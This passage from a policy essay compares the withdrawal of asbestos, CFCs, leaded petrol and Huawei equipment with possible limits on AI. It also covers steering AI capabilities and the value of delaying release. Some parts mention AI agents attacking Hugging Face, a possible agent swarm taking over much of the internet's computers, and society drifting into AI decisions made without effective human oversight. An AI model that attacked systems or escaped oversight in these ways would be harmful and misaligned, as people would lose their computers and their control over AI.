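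The EPA made its case for banning asbestos look weaker by counting only the lives it expected to save over 13 years. A young worker exposed in 1989 might not fall ill until well after that period ended. A regulator trying to withdraw an AI system because of slow harms, such as the gradual loss of skills, could face the same difficulty.

The ruling left in place a ban on a few products, such as flooring felt and corrugated paper, and on any new use of asbestos. It also discouraged the EPA from banning other chemicals. Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered "a dead letter" afterwards.

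Even so, American consumption of asbestos had fallen to 14,600 tonnes by 2000, 98% below its peak. Bans on particular products from 1973 onwards explain some of the fall. Flanagan also points to health concerns and legal liability, which led manufacturers to stop making asbestos products or switch to other materials. Victims' lawsuits had bankrupted some large asbestos companies. Liability therefore helped achieve much of what the 1989 ban was meant to do, though many of the victims had fallen ill before liability had much effect.

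### The 2024 asbestos rule

By 2025 the United States was consuming about 50 tonnes of raw asbestos a year, according to the Geological Survey's summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026). All of it went to chlorine plants, which use asbestos screens to keep chlorine apart from the caustic soda they make alongside it.

Congress had amended the Act in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and must act if it is. In March 2024 it banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) gives users very different amounts of time:

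| Use | What replacing asbestos involves | New or continued use ends |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement car brakes | About $5 more per brake | November 2024 |
| Most sheet gaskets (seals) in chemical plants | Other gaskets, which may wear out sooner | May 2026 |
| Gaskets for making titanium dioxide | Redesigning parts of the reactors | May 2029 |
| Screens in chlorine plants | Converting eight plants for $2.8–3.4 billion | May 2029 to May 2036 |
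| Gaskets at the Savannah River nuclear site | No equally durable substitute found | End of 2037 |

Asbestos brakes and most asbestos gaskets installed before the deadlines can stay until they wear out. The later dates for chlorine plants apply only to companies converting several plants. Under eCFR's *Manufacturing, processing, distribution in commerce and commercial use of chrysotile asbestos diaphragms*, such a company may keep up to two plants on asbestos until 2032, and a company converting more than two may keep one until 2036. For each extension, it must have finished converting other plants by the earlier deadline. This is a useful model for AI, because a company gets more time only if it has made progress.

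The benefits the EPA could quantify, all from avoided cancers, came to only $3,000–6,000 a year, though it expected others. Its estimates of the net effect on the chlorine industry range from a small saving to a cost of $43 million a year. A rule with these figures would have been unlikely to pass the 1991 test. A change in the law made the final step possible, and by then few companies still used asbestos.

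The EPA's chrysotile asbestos rule has survived so far. The agency considered rewriting it in 2025, then told the court in July that it would not (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule, from industry groups that thought it too strict and from unions and health groups that thought it too weak. None of them had shown the concrete injury needed to sue (Engelhardt, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

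The court did not decide whether the rule is lawful, so the asbestos deadlines stand. Later chemical bans may still be overturned. In September another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, and National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* compares that decision's possible effect with that of the 1991 ruling.

### Huawei equipment

Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment to mobile networks in Britain and the United States. Officials feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy on communications or disrupt them. This harm was mainly a future possibility, whereas asbestos had already caused cancers.

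Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after American sanctions made the company's supply chain less reliable. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and must remove what they have by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*. Its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) reports that 35 operators received binding orders in 2022.

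An earlier deadline applied to the core of the network, which routes calls and data. BT, a large British operator, blamed Covid lockdowns for delays, and its chief executive warned that moving too quickly could cause outages. The government then extended the core deadline from January to December 2023, as Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear* reports. BT still missed the new deadline. It had moved more than 99% of its core traffic off Huawei equipment but had not finished moving its older 2G and 3G services, according to Data Center Dynamics' *BT misses Huawei equipment decommission deadline*.

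British operators had to pay to remove Huawei equipment, and BT estimated its own cost at £500 million, the Financial Times reported. Operators that missed the deadline could face fines of up to 10% of revenue or £100,000 a day, according to Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal*.

The US government instead promised to reimburse carriers, most of them small, for removing equipment that it considered a security risk. But Congress provided only $1.9 billion, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the $3.08 billion shortfall lasted until Congress let the agency borrow the money in December 2024, and most carriers then had until May 8, 2026, to finish.

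By mid-June the carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects (42%) as complete, and most of the others had received extensions. Carriers cited trouble getting replacement equipment in about 35% of their latest progress reports, and bad weather or a lack of workers or permits in smaller shares. One larger company, Level 3, received money for only about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

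The extra money probably helped, since only 13 projects had been completed by December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). But the deadline was also approaching, so some carriers might have finished then anyway. In September 2026 the FCC repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The telecoms companies that bought the frequencies therefore funded most of the programme.

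The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude. American carriers have needed more than six years since the law passed in 2020, partly because workers have to climb each mast to replace its equipment. AI software should usually be quicker to replace, but an AI system built into robots or medical devices might not be.

### Why some withdrawals were faster

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol (US) | Asbestos (US) | Huawei equipment |
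|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | Over 1 million tonnes a year worldwide | Nearly all petrol in the early 1970s | 803,000 tonnes in 1973 | 126 funded projects at smaller US carriers; orders to 35 UK operators |
| Evidence of harm | Thinning ozone layer, reported in 1985 | Lead in people's blood | Cancer in exposed workers | Mainly feared spying or disruption |
| Substitutes | Good for most uses within a few years | Unleaded petrol | Good for most uses, expensive for chlorine plants | Equipment from rivals such as Ericsson |
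| Who paid | Companies and customers, with aid for poorer countries | Refiners and drivers | Companies, insurers and customers | Mostly government in the US; operators in the UK |
| Decision to removal | 1987–1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | 1973–1996 | 1989–2037 (planned) | US: 2020, unfinished; UK: 2020–2027 (planned) |
| Exemptions | Inhalers, some laboratory and other uses | Aircraft, racing cars and some off-road engines | Longer deadlines for chlorine and nuclear sites | Case-by-case extensions in the US; separate rules for UK fixed lines |

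Good substitutes seem to matter most. Comparing uses within each of the four cases supports this better than comparing the cases themselves, which differ in too many ways. The same law allowed six months to end the use of asbestos in car brakes but allows more than thirteen years for nuclear gaskets. CFCs remained in inhalers after their use as refrigerants ended, and aircraft still burn leaded fuel long after cars stopped.

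The cost version of the argument about dependence predicts this pattern. None of the late uses was especially common, so the size of users' losses, rather than the number of users, delayed withdrawal. However, regulators chose these deadlines, and the Act requires the EPA to allow a reasonable transition period. The dates therefore show how officials respond to dependence, not how quickly users could have changed if they had to. The users who supplied the evidence also had a reason to ask for more time.

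Governments can police a ban more easily when a product has few producers. A fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, so officials knew whom to watch. But even with a single supplier, removal can still be slow if many customers have to do the work, as with Huawei's equipment in the United States. Advanced AI chips also have few producers, but downloaded model weights have no producer that a government could order to stop.

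A national ban would prevent less of the harm from AI than from asbestos, because other countries' choices matter much more for AI. The world still used about 930,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, but asbestos in a cement roof in Asia does not cause cancer in Americans. A dangerous AI model running abroad could attack American computers.

Visible harm helped persuade governments to act on CFCs and lead, but it has not always been enough, or always been necessary. The harm from asbestos was among the best documented of any industrial material, yet the 1989 ban failed in court. Britain ordered the removal of Huawei equipment without having to show that it had caused any damage. Governments have wider powers on national security grounds than under most health laws, as the suspension of Fable 5 also showed.

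Compensation can make a withdrawal fairer and more acceptable, but promising it without enough funding may slow the work. A small American carrier that expected the government to pay had good reason to wait. British operators expected to cover their own costs and could be fined for delay. But BT is much larger than most of the American carriers, so the contrast does not prove that fines work better than grants.

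Trade penalties also helped reduce the incentive to stay outside the ban. A country outside the Montreal Protocol would do better to join if it lost more from members refusing to trade with it than it gained by continuing to use CFCs. An AI treaty could similarly withhold advanced chips from countries that don't join, at least until they could make their own.

### Replacing a product or giving up its function

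We cannot use these four cases to estimate how often withdrawal succeeds. They are well known partly because governments made substantial progress in withdrawing these technologies, and a list that included fossil fuels or plastics would look much less encouraging. There are also at least as many possible explanations as cases, so nobody can estimate statistically how much each one contributed.

In every case, people could also still do what the old product had let them do. Refrigerators still cooled food, cars still ran, and calls went through another company's equipment. By the time the withdrawal was complete, most users had a substitute that was nearly as good, so they depended little on the old product even though many had once used it. These cases show that a society can withdraw a very widely used technology, but not that it will give up one that has no good replacement.

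Many owners could also keep their existing equipment in use for years. An old refrigerator kept its CFCs until it broke down, and a chemical plant may keep an asbestos gasket until it wears out. But when a provider switches off a hosted model, every customer loses it at the same time. A long notice period would give AI users some of the same flexibility.

Withdrawing one AI model usually resembles replacing Huawei's equipment. The Pentagon could use ChatGPT or Grok instead of Claude, just as BT could buy from Ericsson. But if a society withdrew a general AI capability, such as writing software, across all suppliers, the best substitute might be human programmers, and there would be too few of them if firms had stopped training new ones.

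Of the four cases, the nuclear site at Savannah River comes closest to this. It processes radioactive waste, and its operators could not find a substitute for asbestos gaskets that lasted as long under radiation. Replacing gaskets more often would also have exposed workers to more radiation. The EPA let the site keep processing waste with asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037. It chose that date because the site's liquid waste programme is due to finish then, which would largely end the need for asbestos. Most work that people do with AI has no planned end date.

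Removing a narrower capability is easier to compare with the successful withdrawals. If a government required every AI provider to remove detailed help with making biological weapons, almost all users could carry on as before. Removing the ability to find software flaws would be harder, because defenders need the same skill as attackers. The government could let approved security teams keep using this capability under annual permits, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed yearly exemptions for CFCs in inhalers.

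## How do decision-makers choose between resisting, accepting and steering?

A government that lets approved security teams use a flaw-finding model under annual permits is trying to steer the change the capability brings, rather than ban the capability or leave it alone. Nature reserve managers have thought a good deal about this kind of choice, because climate change is altering their land in ways they cannot undo.

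### Three responses to a changing marsh

Managers of American parks and refuges have traditionally tried to keep or restore the conditions that existed before people disturbed them. Schuurman, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Ecological Transformation*, argue that this is often no longer possible. Under their resist-accept-direct framework, managers can resist a change by working to maintain or restore past conditions, accept it and let the ecosystem develop on its own, or direct it by steering the ecosystem towards new conditions that they prefer.

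Schuurman and colleagues compare this to a boat that strong winds are blowing away from its home port. The crew can start the motor and fight their way back, lower the sail and drift, or use the wind to reach a different harbour.

Schuurman and colleagues compare the options on two dimensions, how intensively managers intervene and how far the ecosystem departs from its past. Resisting and directing both take a lot of work, but only resisting keeps the departure small. Accepting takes little work and allows whatever departure comes. Most people would like a familiar landscape that needs little work, but that isn't possible while a strong force such as warming keeps changing it. Resisting also tends to take more effort each year as the pressure grows.

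Managers at Blackwater National Wildlife Refuge, 12,000 hectares of marsh and wetland on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, use all three options:

| Option | Intervention | Departure from the past | What managers do at Blackwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | High | Low | Spread thin layers of sediment to keep a valuable area of high marsh above the rising water |
| Accept | Low | Whatever the change brings | Leave common reed, a non-native plant, to dominate much of the marsh |
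| Direct | High | High, but chosen | Remove trees so that marsh can spread into forest that salt water is killing |

The sediment gives rare birds such as the saltmarsh sparrow more time, and they may later move to the new marsh. Managers accepted the reed because they had no money to fight it. It protects against storms and traps sediment, but it is poor habitat for many animals.

### Does the framework cover every response?

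Schuurman and colleagues write that "there are no other possible responses" to change besides resisting, accepting and steering it. That is true, but almost by definition. A manager either leaves a change alone or intervenes, and one who intervenes is trying either to keep or restore the old conditions or to create new ones.

Resisting, accepting and steering cover every possible response, but listing them gives no basis for choosing among them. Schuurman and colleagues see this neutrality as a strength, because agencies with different missions can share a vocabulary and then decide by their usual criteria, such as cost, legal duties and what the public wants.

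The labels also depend on which change a manager has in mind, so two managers who agree on every action could still label it differently. Removing trees at Blackwater directs the change in the forest, but it also helps preserve a type of marsh that the refuge would otherwise lose, which looks more like resistance.

Other ecologists divide the options differently, and some list resilience, the ability to recover from a disturbance, as a strategy alongside resistance. Schuurman and colleagues object that resilience is a property of an ecosystem, not something a manager does. The objection is reasonable, but managers can act to increase resilience, and people who write about AI policy often use the idea.

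Schuurman and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework grew out of North American science, with limited input from Indigenous practitioners. That matters because people with different histories on the same land may disagree about which past conditions are worth restoring.

### Finding software flaws

Schuurman and colleagues wrote for land managers, who cannot stop the sea from rising, whereas AI companies choose which models to train. With that difference in mind, the options of resisting, accepting and steering can be applied to an AI model's ability to find software flaws. Here the "past" is a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled specialist.

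A government that wanted to resist would order every provider to remove hacking skill from its models. Defenders would lose the capability as well as attackers, and people could still download open-weight models. Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill during training lowered its model's test score by only about a tenth. Resistance would also take more effort over time, because more groups can afford training as it gets cheaper.

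If the government accepted the capability, anyone could use it. Software makers would use it to find flaws before releasing their products, and criminals would use it to find flaws in products that nobody had updated for years. How quickly people fixed their software would largely determine which group gained more.

Steering could mean giving defenders access first. Anthropic did roughly this in June 2026, when it offered Mythos 5 to selected organisations and gave the public a version with filters. The benefit of early access depends on how long the head start lasts and how defenders use it.

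Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders who get it first repair eight a day. Open-weight models catch up after 93 days, their overall lag in December 2026, although the lag may be longer for hacking. By then the defenders have repaired 744 flaws. But if customers take 30 days to install each repair, only the repairs from the first 63 days are in place, and attackers can still exploit 496 flaws (1,000 − 63 × 8). If customers took a week, 312 would remain. In this hypothetical case, cutting installation time from 30 days to a week helps about as much as giving defenders three more weeks' head start.

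Giving defenders priority would also create dependence. After a few years, security teams might employ fewer people who could find flaws without AI, and a later ban would hurt the defenders the policy was meant to help. A government that chose this policy would need to keep some specialists practiced at finding flaws without AI.

### Limit the capability or prepare for it?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws its main distinction between changing AI and changing the society around it. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most proposals for controlling advanced AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three.

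For a cyberattack on a power grid, the three kinds of adaptation might be:

- **Avoidance:** countries agree to track down and prosecute attackers, which deters some attacks.
- **Defence:** grid operators use AI to find and repair their own flaws, so fewer attacks succeed.
- **Remedy:** hospitals keep backup power and engineers practise restarting the grid, so a successful attack does less damage.

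Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important because cheaper training will make restrictions harder to enforce. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students.

Road safety is an encouraging precedent. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars got seat belts and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable. But that took decades, and Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond.

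In the ecologists' terms, adaptation accepts the spread of a capability but resists its harmful effects. Bernardi and colleagues recommend both adaptation and releasing powerful models in stages, so that society has more time to prepare. Staged release limits who gets a capability and when.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet, and that its largest effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They doubt that powerful AI can be kept in few hands, since the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. Concentration also creates risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a model used by thousands of products can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through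 Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor think automated tools for finding security flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers, so restricting these tools would be counterproductive unless that changed. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support to arguments both for and against restriction, since AI agents carried it out but an open-weight model helped the company respond.

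Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond simple acceptance by also wanting governments to regulate highly consequential uses, require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and encourage defenders to adopt AI. They concede that some of their other proposals, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever arrived. They therefore advise governments to pursue these proposals cautiously and become better prepared to change course.

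That advice is hard to follow for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once released, but easier for measures such as incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help however AI develops.

### Slow down or stop?

Scher and colleagues' international halt would leave existing models in use, so although it looks like the purest form of resistance, it would mean accepting those models' effects on jobs, skills and companionship. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a narrower proposal, a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

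Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says he has become more worried for two reasons. One is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which speeds up progress. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months of the essay, a more capable swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

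On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a possible law. Common Dreams lists its main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
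- Models would have to meet safety thresholds before companies could make them more capable.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

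The plan accepts that AI will keep advancing, steers how companies develop it, and lets the government resist particular models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei also backs three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and other advanced technology. He would therefore resist China's progress more than America's.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that businesses building many small custom models cannot. For example, a $5 million audit would be trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would ruin one with $2 million.

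Congress could answer much of this objection by exempting small developers, as the proposed Kill Switch Act does with its thresholds for computing costs and revenue. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards. An exemption for small businesses would also exempt those models.

Small rivals are not the only ones who suspect that calls for a slowdown are self-interested. After Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (Manton, 2026) pointed out that the company would keep earning billions of dollars while its competitors stood still. China has voiced concern that calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

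Anthropic could well gain from a slowdown, but some of the proposals would also cost it money. For example, a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one would most affect the few companies that already use their models this way. Amodei also opposes letting the rules replace stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm, which a company seeking only to protect itself would probably want. Whether the rules are good also doesn't depend on why he supports them.

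Other critics think the plan is too weak. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to game them, and says AI companies have not fully honoured their promises of employee-like access. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build much more advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would notice if they could not. Whether it can be built safely is probably the central disagreement, because people who share Amodei's confidence have reason to steer, while those who think nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI have reason to want it stopped.

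### What can waiting teach?

A government that doesn't know which of them is right may still have a reason to limit a system for a while. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why, using the decision of whether to develop a natural area. A developer can wait a year before building in a valley, but can't restore the valley after building there. If people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, keeping it intact has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks.

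Suppose a government can either allow wide use of a new AI system at once or limit it to a small group for a year while researchers study it. Wide use brings a benefit of 4 in the first year and, if the system is harmless, another 20 later. But there is a 30% chance that the system is harmful. In that case, firms will depend on it so heavily by the time anyone discovers the harm that nobody can withdraw it, and society loses 30.

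| Decision | Result if harmless | Result if harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow wide use now | 4 + 20 = 24 | 4 − 30 = −26 | 9 |
| Limit the system permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit it for a year, then decide | 20 | 0 | 14 |

A government that considered only the first two rows would allow the system. Limiting it first is better still, because after a year of study the government can expand the system if it is harmless and keep it from spreading if it is harmful. The gain comes entirely from what the government learns in that year. If it learned nothing, it would allow the system anyway and average only 5 (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30), 4 less than if it had allowed the system immediately.

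More generally, limited use gives up 4 for certain and avoids a loss of 30 if the system proves harmful. With a probability of harm p, limited use is better if:

30p > 4, or p > 13%

The loss of 30 depends on how hard the system is to withdraw. If firms kept good fallbacks, so that the government could withdraw a harmful system for a total loss of 10, limited use would be better only if the probability of harm were above 40%. Fallbacks therefore weaken the case for delay, which gives an AI company that wants to release its products quickly some reason to help customers prepare for losing them.

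The calculation also assumes that a year of study would show whether the harm is real. If researchers would detect a real harm only half the time, waiting would be worthwhile only above about 27%. Amodei makes a related point about the 2023 calls to pause AI. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thinks a pause would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thinks today's models are much more informative, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

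Amodei's argument is stronger for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory, such as hacking, than for slow ones, such as loneliness among users of AI companions. Some harms appear only when many people use a system, so limiting its use may delay the evidence as well as the harm.

A restriction can also be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation tends to fix categories too early. If a law labels all AI in insurance "high-risk", it may burden a program that only reads scanned forms as heavily as one that decides claims. Companies may then never discover better ways to organise the work. Officials and licensed companies may also come to depend on the rules and lobby to keep them.

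Suppose there is a 20% chance that a one-year limit becomes permanent even though the system is harmless. The risk of losing the later benefit of 20 adds 0.2 × 20 × (1 − p) to the expected loss from waiting, where p is the probability of harm. Limited use is then better only if p is above about 24%, instead of 13%.

Governments can reverse or delay restrictions on AI. The US government lifted its order against Fable 5 in less than three weeks, and the EU has postponed some of its AI rules. A legislature can also repeal a law, though slowly, whereas nobody can recall published model weights. So the argument for waiting is strongest before the release of an open-weight model, and weaker for a hosted service whose customers have good fallbacks.

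### Accepting by default

Schuurman and colleagues count acceptance as a way of adapting to climate change only if managers choose it deliberately. Accepting the reed at Blackwater is a borderline case, because the managers understood the problem but could not afford another response. People can also accept a change without deciding to.

At Cedar, the insurance company that stopped replacing its clerks, nobody chose to make the firm unable to work without AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen to a whole society. One institution after another hands decisions to AI because doing so seems more efficient. The AI's work then becomes too complicated for people to check, so they rely on other AI systems to check it. Eventually AI makes many important decisions without effective human oversight, though nobody intended any harm.

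Governments are especially likely to accept AI by default because they act more slowly than companies. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen report that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Lawmakers may have had good reasons to take their time, but firms kept building their work around AI.

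Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes the more basic complaint that AI companies sometimes ask people how a model should behave, but not whether anyone should build AI that can replace human workers. It also claims that people would vote against building it if they could. That is less certain, since most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, yet about half use chatbots. But using chatbots doesn't amount to consent, because, as the TikTok experiments showed, people may keep using a product that they would prefer nobody had.

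Schuurman and colleagues suggest a way to make acceptance more deliberate. Managers who let a change run can decide in advance which results would make them intervene, even though they often cannot say what result they want. A regulator that left a model that finds software flaws on the market could commit to restricting it if attackers began exploiting new flaws faster than software makers repaired them, and appoint a team to check every month.

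The regulator would have to account for dependence when setting that threshold. If the model's main users needed seven months to replace it, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and attackers crossed the threshold only once the damage was severe, the damage would continue for seven more months. The regulator could choose an earlier warning sign, or require those users to practise working without the model so that they could give it up sooner.

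## Where do comparisons with irreversible environmental change fail?

Besides applying the resist-accept-direct framework to AI, people have compared AI to invasive species, the world's reliance on fossil fuels, and plastics. In all three cases, preventing the change early would have been much easier than undoing it later. These comparisons are useful, but each leaves out something that affects whether people can contain AI.

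### The invasion curve

When a foreign plant or animal establishes itself, the area it occupies usually grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off once the species has filled most of the places where it can live. Biosecurity agencies call this S-shaped graph the invasion curve. The Victorian Government's *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), from Australia, divides the response into four stages and finds that returns on public money generally fall from each stage to the next. A regional plan from the same state, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, puts rough figures on the returns. The last column adds the nearest equivalents for an AI model:

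| Stage | Where the species is | Return per $1 spent | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Absent | $100 | Not training the model |
| Eradication | A few small populations | $25 | Deleting a few leaked copies |
| Containment | Many populations, spreading fast | $5–10 | Stopping cloud companies from offering it |
| Asset-based protection | Almost everywhere it can live | $1–5 | Repairing the critical software it could attack |

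Suppose a weed doubles its area each year, and a team can clear 10 hectares before each doubling. The team can eradicate the weed only if it covers less than 20 hectares at the start. If it covers 16, the team leaves 6, which grow to 12. The next year the team leaves 2, which grow to 4, and in the third year it clears the rest. If the weed covers 24 hectares, the team leaves 14, which grow to 28, and the team falls further behind every year.

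Real invasions are even harder to eradicate. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that the last survivors are difficult to find and that neighbouring populations often reinvade. Japanese knotweed can regrow from a few centimetres of underground stem.

The invasion curve describes the spread of open-weight models quite well, but it doesn't measure how much people would lose without them. People don't rely on invasive species such as knotweed. *Protecting endemic species from African Catfish invasion* presents a mathematical model of an exception. In one scenario, people near a lake have come to eat the invading catfish, which makes controlling it more expensive. The lake's manager still slows the invasion but no longer finds eradication worthwhile, even though there are few catfish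 at the start. This parallels the argument that dependence on AI raises the cost of containing it.

### Carbon lock-in and hysteresis

Societies continue to burn fossil fuels even when cleaner technologies exist. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, attribute this to equipment, institutions and habits that reinforce each other. Once a company has built a coal plant, for example, it can keep running the plant for little more than the price of fuel. A cleaner replacement has to compete with that low running cost while also recovering the cost of its construction. The company can also use some of its profits to lobby for rules that protect coal.

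Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) argue in *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* that AI is becoming infrastructure that other services need. They point to businesses in Ghana that could not function during a Facebook outage in 2021. Their main concern is environmental harm, but this dependence could make any harm from AI harder to remove. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* similarly warns that public investment in AI infrastructure would commit the public to paying for it for years.

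Unlike the invasion curve, carbon lock-in accounts for the fact that people build some of the obstacles on purpose. Seto and colleagues write that institutional lock-in seldom arises by chance, because powerful groups deliberately shape rules to suit themselves.

A related idea from ecology is hysteresis. *Reflecting on the symmetry of ecosystem tipping points* explains that, in such cases, undoing a change requires reversing its cause well past the point where the change happened. A lake might turn murky when pollution rises above 100 units, but clear again only when pollution falls below 50.

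Firms can behave in the same way. Suppose a firm's clerks answer queries for £3 each, and the firm replaces them when an AI assistant becomes cheaper. Going back would require recruiting and training new clerks, which adds £2 per query. If the price of AI later rises to £4 per query, the firm keeps the AI, although it would never have adopted it at that price. It returns to clerks only if the price goes above £5.

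*Crop booms as regime shifts* documents something similar among farmers in Laos. Investors began leasing rice paddies for banana plantations around 2010 and levelled the terraces and irrigation channels. The plantations disappeared within two years after 2015, but most farmers switched to sugarcane rather than go back to rice. They lacked the tractors and money to restore the paddies, and many had become used to higher incomes.

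The study distinguishes hysteresis from irreversibility, where no reversal of the cause, however large, brings recovery. The farmers faced hysteresis, since machinery and money could have restored the paddies. Most dependence on AI is probably like this too. If a government withdrew an AI system, the old way of working would not return by itself, but a government or firm could restore much of it by paying to train staff.

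### Plastics

Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI to plastics, which spread because they were useful for almost everything. Inventors made celluloid billiard balls in the late 1860s to replace scarce ivory. Production of plastics quadrupled during the Second World War, and manufacturers then put them into packaging, toys and medical equipment. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. By then, removing plastics would have meant redesigning thousands of products. The United States still has no unifying federal law on recycling, only narrow rules such as a 2015 ban on plastic microbeads in some products.

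Like plastics, AI enters people's lives inside other products. The article cites a finding that almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. People who don't know they are using AI can hardly prepare to lose it, and they cannot easily avoid it as consumers.

Plastic waste would stay in the sea even if every plastics factory closed, whereas a hosted AI model stops doing further harm at once when its provider switches it off, although earlier damage remains. The history of plastics is therefore a better guide to how dependence on AI builds up than to how hard it would be to stop the harm from AI.

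### A few developers instead of billions of polluters

A few companies and states drive AI development, so governments have more control over AI than park managers have over global warming, and containment is easier. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of greenhouse gas emitters with a handful of AI labs and "a dozen or two states that matter".

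The best reply is that the number of developers will grow as training gets cheaper, and that even two rivals can fail to agree. However, the essay presents a fairly hopeful view of rivals. China refused binding climate targets for years but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, so a country that obstructs an agreement today may not always do so.

Josephine Schwab, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the Paris Agreement failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty. She wants an AI treaty to penalize countries that leave, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade measures. AI has fewer important players than climate change, which should make penalties easier to arrange, but some of those players are the countries that would be hardest to punish.

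The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws lessons from the European Union's carbon market. The EU capped emissions in 2005 and let polluters trade permits. It issued too many at first and their price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%.

A cap on the compute used for training would have far fewer sites to cover than a cap on carbon emissions. But a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about as much warming today as it did in 2005, whereas the same amount of compute trains a more capable model every year. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, regulators would have to cut the cap by 90% every year to stop the best permitted model from improving.

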